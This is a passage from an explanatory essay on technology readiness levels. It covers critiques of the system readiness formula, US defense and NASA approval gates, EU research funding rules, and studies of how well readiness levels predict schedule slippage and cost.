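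Because the formula multiplies the two levels, a part at level 4 with a link at level 6 contributes as much as a part at level 6 with a link at level 4. This is another assumption, and neither scale's definition supports it.

Sauser and colleagues compare their method to a grade point average, which also turns ordinal grades into numbers. They accept that scores produced this way can't be compared between different systems, much as it is hard to compare a physics student's average with a biology student's, but they think the score can show how one system is progressing.

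This is partly right. If the design stays the same and some parts or links advance while none slip back, the score rises whatever the labels are. But suppose a manager can afford to advance one part of system X, either from level 4 to 5 or, in an earlier version of the system, from level 8 to 9. Both steps add the same amount to the score with the usual labels, but the step from 8 to 9 adds four times as much with the new ones. Sauser and colleagues recommend using the score to decide where to spend money, and that decision depends on the size of the steps.

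### Kujawski's critique and the reply

Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected at a defense industry conference in 2010 that readiness levels are ordinal. The later journal version, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013), calls the matrix operations "meaningless" and the result "potentially misleading". By then several major defense programs had started using the score.

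He also showed that the formula can give strange results even if the levels are treated as ordinary numbers. In his three-part example, adding a link at level 9 between parts 1 and 3 raises part 3's score from 0.59 to 0.73. Part 3's technology is only at level 6 of 9, or 0.67, so the link makes the part appear more ready than its own technology. Sauser and colleagues could object that, by their definition, a link at level 9 implies parts at level 9. But their own ship example breaks that condition, and a link at level 8 would also lift part 3 above 0.67.

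An average can also hide a serious gap. Suppose a system has three parts, all at level 9. Two of the links between them are also at level 9, but the third is at level 1, meaning that engineers have only chosen a medium for it. The system scores 0.80, just enough for production, although two of its parts can't yet communicate. Sauser and colleagues warn against judging a system by this single number and tell managers to look at the parts' scores as well. Here those are 0.70, 1.00 and 0.70, so a manager who checked them would see the problem.

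Kujawski's alternatives need no arithmetic. One is a table that counts how many parts and links are at each level. The other gives the lowest level among the parts and the lowest among the links, which is (6, 1) for his example. The 1 shows that a link has barely begun, which a reader couldn't tell from 0.52. He admits that neither alternative can be used to estimate the cost or time needed to reach the next phase.

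Sauser replied, in an email that Kujawski showed at the conference, that he could offer counterarguments and that the score was working well for his customers as a management tool. He offered to put Kujawski in touch with those customers. Kujawski says he asked for the contact details and never got them.

Another defense is that the rating process is useful whatever one thinks of the number. In a list of lessons learned, Sauser writes that grading parts and the links between them "brings about insightful discussions across the team". He also notes there that programs tend to play down integration and so overestimate their maturity. Sauser (2012), in *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools*, adds that a framework for collecting the evidence should not become a "check the box" event. He reports trials with Army and Navy organizations, Lockheed Martin and Northrop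 Grumman, but concedes that the method had not made assessments less subjective, although his group had described the levels in 2008 as an "objective numerical scale".

Teams plausibly benefit from having to grade every link. But they would have the same discussion by filling in Kujawski's table, so this is an argument for the integration levels, not the formula. A number meant only to prompt discussion also doesn't need ranges that match it to the phases of a program. Customer satisfaction doesn't show that the score is valid, since customers may be pleased with the discussion rather than the score. Sauser and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they still needed real cases to establish whether the score was valid.

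Ross tried to fix the formula. His version multiplies each part's readiness level by the average level of its links and by a grade for how ready manufacturers are to produce it, after adjusting both for the stage of research. He wanted to keep a part's score from exceeding its readiness level, so that a mature part couldn't hide an immature one. But in his example, a laser weapon, the cooling and electrical systems score 3.29 and 3.43, although both are at level 3. He suggests capping the adjusted values at 1, which would prevent this, but the method would still multiply and average ordinal numbers.

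According to Ross, the Department of Defense had not formally adopted integration or system readiness levels across its programs by 2016. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2026) presents these levels as an attempt to fix the older methods, and warns that averaging the parts' levels and taking the lowest both "oversimplify a complex problem". Averaging is the more flawed of the two because it can rank two systems in the wrong order, whereas the lowest level is true but incomplete.

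People remained interested in grading the links between parts after the argument over the formula ended. The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) records a workshop on whether such levels could help the US Army get new technology to soldiers faster. One speaker doubted that people across the department understood how complex it is to combine separately developed components into a finished defense system.

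## How levels are used to approve or stop a project

Agencies use readiness levels mainly to decide whether a project should go ahead. They choose a checkpoint, called a gate, usually just before spending rises steeply, and set a level that every critical technology must reach by then. If a technology falls short, the agency can delay the project, switch to a more mature technology, or lower the requirements enough for an older technology to meet them.

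At a gate, officials only need to know whether each technology has reached the required level, so an ordinal scale is good enough. They don't have to average the levels or decide how far apart they are, as they would to calculate a system readiness level.

### The 1999 GAO report

The US Department of Defense adopted readiness levels after auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) recommended them. In the late 1990s, the department was planning to raise its yearly spending on new weapons by 40%, to about $60 billion, and a Senate subcommittee asked GAO how to bring new technology into weapons with less trouble. For *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), GAO examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapons programs and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached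 when it entered the product.

The answers ranged from level 2 to level 9. The lowest was for a sensor in the Army's BAT, a munition meant to find tanks by their sound. When the Army launched the program, the sensor existed only in paper studies, and more than six years passed before anyone built a prototype. The highest was for the Virginia-class submarine's periscope, which sends its pictures down a cable instead of through a tube that crosses every deck. The Navy had tested it at sea on another submarine in 1992 and 1993 before requiring it for the new class in 1995. If the periscope had failed after that, the Navy would have had to redesign much of the submarine.

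GAO found that programs launched with immature technology tended to run late and over budget, while those with mature technology mostly did not. But the managers already knew how their programs had turned out when they graded the technology, and GAO had chosen the companies for their success.

GAO recommended that key technologies reach level 7 before the department commits to developing and producing a weapon. Most of the leading companies GAO visited waited for level 8. In GAO's example of an aircraft radio, engineers at level 6 have demonstrated a generic model in a laboratory, and at level 7 they have put it in a case like the final one and demonstrated it aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft. Research organizations would bring a technology to level 6 before handing it to a weapons program, which would usually take it to level 7. The Air Force Research Laboratory already used levels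 6 and 7 as its limits for acceptable risk.

GAO allowed exceptions to the level 7 minimum, although Héder describes it as applying in any circumstances. A program with plenty of time and money might accept a lower level, and a technology that the whole product depended on might need a higher one.

GAO also looked at why the department kept accepting immature technology. Research organizations usually had enough money to reach about level 5, while weapons programs had far more, so putting a technology in a weapon was often the practical way to finish developing it. Programs also won funding by promising unmatched performance, which favored new technology. Once a program had started, a manager who asked for another year to solve a technical problem could lose the money for the next phase.

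GAO wanted program managers to have the power to refuse immature technology. The Department of Defense agreed with most of the report but replied that managers already had this power. GAO disagreed, because fixed requirements often left managers no choice. The Army's Comanche helicopter, for example, had to include advanced sensors and electronics that were only at level 3 when the program began.

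### What US law required, and what it requires now

The Department of Defense formally endorsed readiness levels in 2001 and issued its first handbook on assessments in 2003, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). By 2005 its rules called for an assessment at Milestone B, when officials approve the start of full development, and at Milestone C, when they approve the first production.

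The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2005) describes a process in which the program manager listed the critical technologies and experts from outside the program graded them. For the largest programs, a senior science official then reviewed the grades and advised the decision-maker. An official who disagreed with the grades could send them back or order another assessment. Each year, the department also had to justify to Congress every major program that had entered development with a critical technology not yet demonstrated in a relevant environment.

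This was a lower standard than GAO had recommended. The department normally considered a technology mature once a prototype had worked in a relevant environment, which is level 6. In its reply to GAO in 1999, it had agreed that programs should wait for level 7.

Congress also put the gate into law, in a section of the U.S. Code, *Major defense acquisition programs*, that dates from 2006. By 2009, according to that year's edition of the Department of Defense's deskbook, the official who approved a major program at Milestone B had to certify that its technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. A 2009 amendment required the official to base the certification on an independent review. Officials could waive the requirement if that was necessary to meet critical national security objectives, but they had to tell Congress, and the program's budget documents had to show clearly that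 the program had not met the standard.

In December 2024 Congress weakened this requirement by replacing the certification with a list of factors that the official must consider. It also removed the waiver. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code requires the official to confirm in a signed record that the decision took these factors into account, including whether the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. The official must send the record to Congress within 15 days. The law therefore appears to let an official who has considered the problem approve a program with an immature technology without an exception.

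Another section of the U.S. Code, *Independent technical risk assessments*, still requires the department to conduct an independent assessment before Milestone B and identify any critical technology not yet successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. So an official should know about any immature technology before deciding, even though the law no longer requires a certificate that there is none.

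The department's detailed advice on readiness levels has never had the same force. Its 2023 guidebook is not mandatory. A program that undergoes an independent risk assessment still has to assess and document the maturity of its critical technologies, but it doesn't have to write a separate report on technology readiness. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) notes that some agencies had played down these assessments or questioned their value, and GAO hoped to revive them.

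### NASA's gate at level 6

NASA expects new technology to reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, where engineers show that their design can meet the mission's requirements at an acceptable risk. Soon afterwards, NASA commits to a cost and a launch date. If a technology turns out not to work after that, the project will probably cost more and launch later.

NASA has a practical reason to ask for level 6 instead of 7. GAO pointed out in 1999 that level 6 is the highest a space technology can reach without operating in space. If NASA required level 7, it would have to fly a prototype of every new technology before committing to the mission that needed it.

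The rule is not an absolute barrier, and not all of the major projects that GAO reviewed in 2024 reported meeting it.

| Organization | Checkpoint | Level expected |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 1999 | Launch of a weapons program | 6 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 1999 | Start of engineering and manufacturing development | 7 |
| Most leading companies GAO visited, 1999 | Start of product development | 8 |
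| GAO's recommendation, 1999 | Commitment to develop and produce a weapon | 7 |
| Department of Defense, 2005 | Start of system development (Milestone B) | 6, in effect |
| NASA | Preliminary design review | 6 |

The numbers vary partly because organizations commit to projects at different times. In 1999 the Department of Defense launched its programs several years earlier in a product's development than the companies did.

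### From the European Space Agency to EU research funding

The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. Its 2008 handbook followed NASA's version closely, even reusing NASA's drawing of the levels as a thermometer, but added a procedure for assessments and more advice on software. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, a standard for space systems that gives three examples for each level and lists the achievements a team must document. ESA replaced its own definitions with the standard, while NASA kept its own.

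The European Union took up the scale for a different purpose. Héder recounts that the European Commission had asked a group of experts from large industries how to strengthen fields such as nanotechnology and advanced materials. In 2011 the group argued that Europe was good at basic research but turned too little of it into products, a gap often called the valley of death. It recommended that the EU use readiness levels throughout its research funding. Many of the companies involved already used them because ESA and military customers required it.

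The levels then appeared in the 2014–15 calls for proposals of Horizon 2020, the EU's main research program. Projects under one call, for electronics printed on paper, were to start at level 3 and aim for level 5. Nanotechnology projects were generally to start at level 4 or 5 and aim for 6. Others were to work between levels 5 and 7. The health calls did not use the scale.

The Commission used levels to decide which projects could apply for particular funding, so a project could be excluded for being too mature as well as too immature. At the American Milestone B, by contrast, officials decide whether a particular program can move to its next stage.

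### What the EU left out

In NASA's 1989 scheme, the required level varied with the technology, and research programs overlapped. Many EU calls instead had a fixed starting level and a fixed target, with no overlap between one kind of funding and the next. The Commission defined each level in one line and, outside a few fields such as space, gave no criteria for deciding whether a technology had reached it. The energy calls, however, set three ranges for different technologies and gave some guidance on assessing level 7 and above.

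Héder thinks that the missing criteria will cause confusion, because applicants and reviewers have no agreed way to decide what level a technology is at. The problem is worse for software than for spacecraft, because a spacecraft's operational environment hardly changes while software's changes all the time. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method that computers use to check that nobody has altered a message. It was once safe in practice and would have counted as level 9. As computing became cheaper, attackers could afford to forge messages, and SHA-1 became obsolete although the method itself had not changed. In such a field, a level means little without a date and a description of the environment.

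Fixed ranges can also split the work in the wrong place. If one grant ends at level 6 and another begins there, one organization may develop a technology and another may have to finish it. Much of what the first team knows is hard to write down, so the second team may have to rediscover it. Héder thinks this is why NASA usually kept a technology with its research office until level 7.

He also doubts that the grants were large enough. The Fast Track to Innovation scheme was meant to bring nearly finished technologies to market with grants of up to €3 million. Grants for work in the middle of the scale were about the same size, although the last levels generally cost far more. The experts behind the policy seemed to expect almost every project to succeed, and called the return on one stage of investment "de-facto guaranteed". A product at level 9 can still fail because nobody wants to buy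 it. Australia's renewable energy agency uses a separate six-level scale to track commercial progress, from a hypothetical business case to an investment that banks consider routine.

Héder concludes that the EU's use of the scale carries a high risk of harm. He made this prediction in 2016 and 2017, when hardly any of the projects funded under the new rules had finished, and he had no data on their results. But his comparison of the documents shows that the EU adopted the nine levels without most of the rules that had made them useful to NASA.

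### Reasons to misstate a level

When money depends on a level, people have a reason to misreport it. The managers who graded their technologies for GAO in 1999 had less at stake than a manager facing Milestone B, because the department and the companies had already made their decisions. A high readiness level helps a manager start a program too early, exaggerate performance and understate risks, and GAO's *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (2000) warned Congress that the military's way of buying weapons had built-in incentives to do all three.

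At an American gate, teams nearly always face pressure to claim a higher level, but EU funding ranges can also give them a reason to claim a lower one. Suppose a call funds projects that start at level 5 and aim for level 7. A team at level 4 has a reason to claim level 5, and a team already at level 7 has a reason to claim a lower level because it has finished the work the call will pay for. Héder warned that applicants would abuse the levels to win funding, though he did not say whether they would overstate or understate them. Without criteria for each field, a reviewer would struggle to prove either team wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often applicants misstate their level.

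Independent reviewers can catch an inflated readiness level, but a risky part can still pass a review if its team doesn't list it as critical. GAO had this concern about the solar array on NASA's Lucy spacecraft.

### Adapting the scale without losing the common language

The European Association of Research and Technology Organisations (EARTO), which represents applied research institutes, criticized the EU's approach as it was being introduced. In *The TRL Scale as a Research & Innovation Policy Tool* (2014), EARTO said the levels in the calls lacked proper definitions and examples, which could make communication harder. It still thought the scale could help judge which projects were eligible for funding if the EU adapted it.

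EARTO's main concern was that projects suffer setbacks, while the scale suggests steady progress. A product in trial production, for example, may turn out to be impossible to manufacture as designed, and its developers then have to return to research. If their grant covers only the higher levels, they may have to stop, and the money already spent may be wasted. EARTO therefore wanted every stage of funding to allow some research. It also wanted the levels to match the EU's limits on public subsidies, which allow governments to pay for all of a project's fundamental research but only a quarter of its late development work. EARTO's members work at every level and depend partly on such funding, so they would benefit from more flexible rules, but the setbacks it described do happen.

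EARTO also proposed broadening the levels to cover manufacturing, markets and whether an organization is ready to use the technology. This proposal is less convincing. All of these factors matter, but if one number covers them all, a reader can't tell whether a project is at level 5 because of its technology or its business plan.

Some American defense organizations grade these things separately. MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, lists five scales in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026). They cover the technology, its manufacture, the commitment of prospective buyers, whether the technology meets a funded military requirement, and whether soldiers are willing and able to use it. The last two are new. *Defense Acquisition Magazine* (2025) explains that the three older scales had allowed technologists to lose sight of what soldiers needed. Grading a project on five scales takes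 more work than giving it one grade, but it shows where the problem is.

Héder and EARTO see value in a common scale. Education and company culture vary a good deal across Europe, and shared terms could help a laboratory in one country explain its progress to a manufacturer in another. A common scale also encourages people to test their technology and record the results.

Different fields can use the same levels without requiring the same tests. The US Department of Health and Human Services kept the nine levels but rewrote each one for developing drugs. The Department of Defense's 2005 deskbook has separate lists of tests for aircraft, ground vehicles, missiles and ships. For a missile's guidance sensor, for example, a test from a tower overlooking a target may be enough for level 5 if motion doesn't affect the sensor. Motion almost always does, so engineers normally have to test the sensor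 while an aircraft or missile carries it. Separate tests give specialists something definite to check, and outsiders can still compare the levels. The EU could have borrowed much of this work when it adopted the scale.

### What a gate can do without a forecast

The same deskbook says that an assessment "does not predict future performance" and is only a report on what a program has accomplished. That is enough for a gate, because officials need to know whether someone has demonstrated the technology, not how long the remaining work will take.

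A gate forces people to produce this evidence while changing course is still fairly cheap. Before full development begins, a small laboratory team can spend another year on a problem, but later many engineers may be waiting for the answer. A gate can also give a manager grounds to refuse a technology that others are keen to include.

In GAO's 1999 cases, people sometimes made good use of this chance to wait or choose something else. Hughes put off developing a new satellite until its solar cells were mature, which took more than ten years. When a new system for ejecting weapons from the Virginia-class submarine did not mature as expected, the Navy used an existing one. Hughes and the Navy only had to recognize that the technology was not ready yet, without predicting when it would be.

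A technology can reach the required level and still be left out of the product. Ford brought a night-vision system for drivers to level 8, at which it would normally accept a new technology, but the team designing a new Jaguar turned the system down because it cost too much.

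## What a level says about remaining time and cost

Anyone who sets a budget or a launch date needs a forecast of the remaining time and cost, and may be tempted to base it on readiness levels. Several researchers have checked these levels against the records of past projects. Nearly all of their data come from US government programs, and most of the samples are small.

### Delays in 28 NASA programs

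Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, examined 28 NASA programs using data from an earlier study of cost growth by Tzesan Lee and Dale Thomas. The data included the level of each program's technology at the start, how long managers first expected the program to take, and how long it took. They calculated each program's slippage as the extra time divided by the first estimate. A program that managers expected to take five years but that took eight slipped by 60%.

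They needed one level for each program, but its parts were at different levels, so they averaged the parts' levels, giving more weight to expensive parts, and rounded down. An average of 4.62 became level 4. Like the system readiness level, this method averages ordinal numbers.

| Level at start | Average slippage | Average on fitted curve | Maximum on fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
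| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The curve for the average is

slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

where a slippage of 1 means 100%. On this curve, each extra level at the start cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The worst cases shrink at almost the same rate. But at every level, even level 4, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. This surprised Dubos and colleagues, who guessed that the managers of those programs had allowed plenty of spare time in their first estimates.

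They then calculated how much spare time, or margin, a manager should add. They assumed that slippage at each level follows a bell curve centered on the fitted average, with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range. For level 6 the range is 0 to 67%, so the standard deviation is about 17%. A manager who adds 30% to the first estimate has an even chance of finishing in time. Adding 43% raises the chance to 80%, and 56% raises it to 95%. For a program first estimated at five years, those margins give totals of 6.5, about 7.2 and 7.8 years.

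These margins are probably too small. Dubos and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to show whether slippage follows a bell curve. They also had only about six programs at each level, and the range in a sample of six from a bell curve is usually about two and a half standard deviations, not the four that the margins assume. With that correction, a manager at level 6 would need a margin of about 51% for an 80% chance of staying within it, and 72% for a 95% chance.

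### How much of the delay the level explains

The fitted curve for the average has an R² of 0.94, which means it accounts for 94% of the variation among the five averages it was fitted to, one per starting level. That figure overstates how much of an individual program's delay the starting level explains, because averaging hides the differences between programs that started at the same level. At level 4, slippage ranged from almost none to about 200%.

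Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, reexamined the same 28 programs and challenged several claims about how levels relate to schedule risk and how to model it. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report that when Conrow fitted schedule changes to levels using Lee and Thomas's data, he got an R² of only 0.26. When he repeated Dubos and colleagues' calculations and adjusted for the small sample, he got 0.52 and 0.02. The adjustment alone would lower 0.94 only to 0.92, so he must have changed something else, probably by fitting individual programs instead of averages.

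If 0.26 is about right, the starting level accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in delay. That is still useful to an agency with many programs, but of little use to the manager of a single program.

Dubos and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but two of them had already accepted part of the criticism. In 2010, Dubos and Saleh wrote in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* that technology maturity alone could not explain the size or variation of the delays. They suggested that the number of instruments on a spacecraft also matters, because the spacecraft can't launch until the slowest one is ready. If each instrument independently has an 80% chance of being on time, a spacecraft with five instruments has only a 33% chance, compared with 80% for a spacecraft with one, even though all the instruments are at the same level.

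Dubos and Saleh also looked at 18 NASA missions launched since the late 1990s. Most launched later than NASA had estimated at the preliminary design review, and eight were more than a year late. Either some missions had not reached the expected level 6 by that review, or level 6 did not prevent long delays.

### GAO's comparison of four products

GAO's evidence is better known. Its 1999 report gave the cost growth and delay of four products, and its 2020 guide reprinted the figures.

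| Product | Levels of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

The products differed in more than their technology readiness. The two that ran late were military and had five new technologies each, while the two that ran on time were commercial and had only one or two. GAO also warns that the Army changed the Comanche's scope, funding and pace for reasons unrelated to its technology. The Comanche's technologies were slightly more advanced than the BAT's, but the helicopter had the longer delay and larger cost growth, the opposite of what their readiness levels would suggest.

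The table is good evidence that immature technology can accompany serious trouble, but four products are too few to calculate how much trouble to expect at level 4 or 5.

### How long each step takes

Slippage depends on what managers promised at the start, so a more direct approach is to record how many years technologies take to move from one level to the next. Peisen and colleagues did this for NASA in 1999 by interviewing its staff about 19 aeronautical technologies. Twelve had reached level 9 and the other seven level 6. The figures below can be calculated from the full list of times, which El-Khoury and Kenley published.

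| Level | Years to next level: median (range) | Years to level 9: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (0.2–5) | 14.4 (3.4–47) |
| 2 | 1.0 (0.1–5) | 13.2 (2.6–44) |
| 3 | 1.0 (0.1–7.5) | 12.0 (2.3–43) |
| 4 | 1.0 (0.2–4) | 9.8 (2.0–42) |
| 5 | 1.0 (0.1–22) | 6.8 (1.7–41) |
| 6 | 1.3 (0–8) | 5.4 (1.3–19) |
| 7 | 1.4 (0–12) | 4.4 (0.6–13) |
| 8 | 1.0 (0–11) | 1.0 (0–11) |

The last column covers only the 12 technologies that reached level 9. A typical step took about a year at every level, but a few steps took far longer, so the typical total is much more than eight years.

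The median remaining time falls as the level rises, but the ranges overlap so much that a level is a poor guide to the time any single technology has left. The Surface Movement Advisor, which helps airports manage aircraft on the ground, went from level 1 to level 9 in 3.4 years. The tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swing forward after takeoff, needed another 19 years after reaching level 6. At level 6, the 12 technologies had between 10% and 75% of their total development time left.

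Some of these figures are rough because interviewees sometimes couldn't remember the dates, and Peisen and colleagues smoothed the gaps. A graphite-fiber bushing for jet engines, for example, is listed at exactly 1.9 years for each of its eight steps, which looks like a total divided evenly.

El-Khoury and Kenley used the list to test GAO's advice to wait for level 7. They found that the standard deviation of the remaining time was above 10 years up to level 5, dropped to 5.6 years at level 6 and kept falling, which they took as support for GAO. But almost all of the drop at level 6 comes from the tiltrotor, which spent 22 years between levels 5 and 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6. Uncertainty still declines as a technology advances, if only because fewer steps remain, but the list gives no strong reason to wait for one level rather than another.

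El-Khoury and Kenley also found that a technology that starts fast tends to stay fast up to about level 5. The times for the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect match. (Smoothing may have inflated this, because dividing a total time evenly among steps makes neighboring steps look alike.) The times for steps after level 6 have almost no relation to the early ones, so a team's quick progress to level 5 is no reason to expect a quick finish. They suggest that this is because a technology often passes at that point from a research laboratory to people who build operational systems.

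Their best forecasting method predicted a technology's later step times from its earlier ones. Its typical error was 15% lower than that of using the median time for each step. They worried that the method had fitted quirks of the 19 technologies, so they recommended using the medians until someone collects more data.

A much larger set covers 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between 2005 and 2009, but it records the dates that project teams promised in briefings, not the dates they achieved. El-Khoury and Kenley read these dates off low-resolution charts, with errors of up to half a year. They added random noise to imitate real delays and found that each step was significantly shorter than a longer stretch containing it, which shows little more than that each step takes some time.

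### Satellites, voice controls and nuclear waste

Individual histories help explain why the times vary so much. *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) gives a timeline for GPS. It began when researchers tracking Sputnik realized that they could work out a satellite's orbit from the changing frequency of its signal, and that if they knew the orbit, they should be able to work out a receiver's position. GPS reached level 3 after 11 years, level 6 after 16.3 and level 9 after 22.7.

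Ford's voice controls, which let a driver operate the radio or windows by speaking, took 16 years to get from level 3 to level 9, compared with 11.7 for GPS. They took longer mainly because they spent about ten years in early development. In 1993 Ford found that processors had become fast enough and memory cheap enough, and that drivers wanted more features with less distraction. Two years later the technology was at level 8. No one could have told from its level alone in 1990 that its progress depended on another industry's products.

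Experts may predict the remaining time better if they grade more than the technology. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy had to stabilize nuclear materials left over from weapons production, and a panel scored the candidate technologies each year. The panel considered whether the process and equipment worked, whether a building was available, and whether the safety reviews were finished. Kenley and Creque (1999) concluded that the combined score strongly predicted the time remaining until a technology went into operation.

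Crépin and colleagues list 27 of these assessments, with the time each technology still needed. In 12 of them, the technology had at least reached a prototype that worked with radioactive material at the site where it would be used, and the median remaining time was about 1.5 years. In the other 15, it was about 2.6 years. More mature technologies thus tended to need less time, but the spread is again wide. Even among nine assessments with exactly the same score, the remaining time ranged from one month to more than three years.

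Crépin and colleagues converted the Department of Energy's scores into readiness levels and concluded that nuclear and aerospace technologies take very similar times to develop. But they tried 33 ways to make the conversion and chose one partly for how well the resulting times matched NASA's, so the match is weak evidence that the two industries are alike.

### Where the money goes

Cost rises much more steeply than time as a technology moves up the scale. According to Héder's summary of the cost notes in Mankins's white paper, levels 1 and 2 cost a mission program very little, because scientists at universities and research centers do the work anyway. Level 3 has a small cost of its own. Level 4 costs several times as much as level 3, and level 5 several times as much as level 4. The cost keeps rising to level 8, the most expensive, although Mankins stressed that the figures depend heavily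 on the technology.

Héder reports that a chief scientist at Boeing later reviewed the company's research and development and found that most projects reached level 6 before the company had committed 10% of their total funds. Level 6 is two-thirds of the way up the scale, but projects at that level typically had a little under half of their development time left in Peisen's list, and most at Boeing had more than 90% of their funds left to commit. The two groups of projects are different, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who takes level 6 to mean two-thirds finished will badly underestimate the remaining cost.

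The work after level 6 costs so much because it involves far more people and equipment. NASA's 1991 technology plan shows the same pattern at an earlier stage. It gave a third of the money to basic projects at levels 1 to 5 and two-thirds to far fewer focused projects, which went up to level 7.

Conrow tried to correct for the uneven steps. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, he asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 possible pairs of levels, and fitted a curve to their answers:

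adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × level³

On this curve level 6 becomes 2.9 and level 9 becomes 9.1, so the experts considered a technology at level 6 about a third as mature as one at level 9. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that an expert can say what it means for one technology to be three times as mature as another. They would rather ask about something measurable, such as the chance of meeting a schedule or the risk of exceeding a budget.

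In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) worked more directly, using cost records from recent NASA missions, including records for instruments on the Curiosity Mars rover. They note that the relative size of the steps between levels can vary from one technology to another, in which case no single curve can convert levels into cost. Rhodes and Chen, both of NASA, add that immature technology raises the lifetime cost of a space transportation system and makes the increase hard to predict.

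### Technologies that never finish

All these times and costs have survivorship bias. Peisen and colleagues included only technologies that had reached at least level 6, and Dubos and colleagues could not include canceled programs, which have no final duration to compare with the first estimate. Terrain-relative navigation took 32 years but eventually landed a rover, whereas a technology abandoned at level 4 appears in none of these averages. This bias probably makes the remaining time look too short, because managers are more likely to cancel slow projects than fast ones.

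Héder recounts that NASA's 1991 plan was to end enough basic projects each year to free 15–20% of their budget for new ones. He estimates that 50–60% of projects would drop out if they typically spent five years in the program. Four annual cuts would remove about that share, and five would remove 56–67%. Many of the cancelled technologies may have been sound, since NASA was making room for new ideas as well as ending failures.

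Nobody seems to have measured the drop-out rate at each level, so Héder worked through an example that assumed the same rate at all eight steps. If 10% of the remaining technologies drop out at each step, about 43% of those that start at level 1 reach level 9 (0.9⁸). By the same method, about 73% of those at level 6 would get through the remaining three steps (0.9³).

| Drop-out at each step | Reach level 9 from level 1 | Reach level 9 from level 6 |
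|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 86% |
| 10% | 43% | 73% |
| 15% | 27% | 61% |
| 20% | 17% | 51% |

If 10% of technologies drop out at each step, more than half of those at level 1 never reach level 9, so 14 years cannot be the median time to completion for the whole group, which has no finite median. The real rates surely differ between levels and fields, and Héder offers his figures only as a thought experiment.

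A technology can also stall at a late stage. Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready* describes a study of three aircraft technologies that reached level 6 but never made it onto a new aircraft: riblets (tiny grooves that reduce drag), coatings that keep insects from sticking to a wing, and a system for actively controlling airflow. The researchers blamed problems in everyday service, such as wear and maintenance, which the readiness assessments had not covered.

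For a funder with many projects, drop-out rates may be more useful than dates. The funder can plan around an estimate that, say, a third of its projects will advance, without knowing which ones. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says that its statistical model can predict how projects move up the scale, and that data on teams and integration difficulty would improve the model.

### Lateness and distance

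Dubos and colleagues measured how late programs ran against their plans, not how far they were from a goal. Suppose two programs both start at level 4, and their managers expect one to take four years and the other ten. With the average slippage of 78%, the first would take about seven years and the second about 18. The level affects how much to extend each estimate, but the difference between seven and 18 years comes entirely from the managers' estimates. The slippage figure therefore can't predict how long a program will take unless someone has already made an estimate.

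Such an estimate assumes that engineers know roughly what they have to build, which they may not at an early stage. Dubos and colleagues quote GAO's testimony to Congress in 2007 that there was "no way to estimate" how long a satellite system would take while its critical technologies were still in the early stages of discovery and invention.

Estimating from step times doesn't require a plan, but the times come from technologies that had a known use and, in most cases, a finished product. Someone also has to decide which of those technologies resemble the new one. Reeves, Kayat and Lim faced this difficulty in *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, which forecasts delays in NASA's plans to return to the Moon. They argue that to learn from an old project, a forecaster has to know whether it had enough money, whether a mission was waiting for it, and whether that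 mission could have managed without it. A crash program and a project with barely enough money to continue may pass through the same levels at very different speeds.

Cole, Reeves and Williams-Byrd later looked for ways to estimate development between levels 2 and 6. They started with 20 characteristics of a technology and still found gaps in the data.

Most new technologies have no close match in the past. No one had built a permanent habitat on the Moon, so Reeves and colleagues proposed using research stations in the Arctic and under the sea as stand-ins.

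## Measures of how hard the remaining steps are

In NASA's systems engineering handbook, a readiness level describes a technology's "performance history". Two technologies at the same level can have very different amounts of work ahead. At level 4, one may need only ordinary engineering, while the other may depend on a discovery that nobody has made. Estimating how far each is from use also requires judging how hard the remaining steps will be.

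### Mankins's five grades of difficulty

Three years after his white paper on readiness levels, Mankins (1998) proposed a second scale to go with them in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)*. It has five grades for how hard it will be to reach a technology's goals, including those for performance, reliability and cost. He gave each grade a chance of success and advice on how many approaches to try, and illustrated the first four with engines and radio devices.

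| Grade | Expected difficulty | Chance of success | Approaches to pursue | Example: a new engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | 99% | One, for a short time | Twice the thrust of an existing engine |
| 2 | Moderate | 90% | One, early enough to try another if it fails | Fires a few times, where existing engines fire once |
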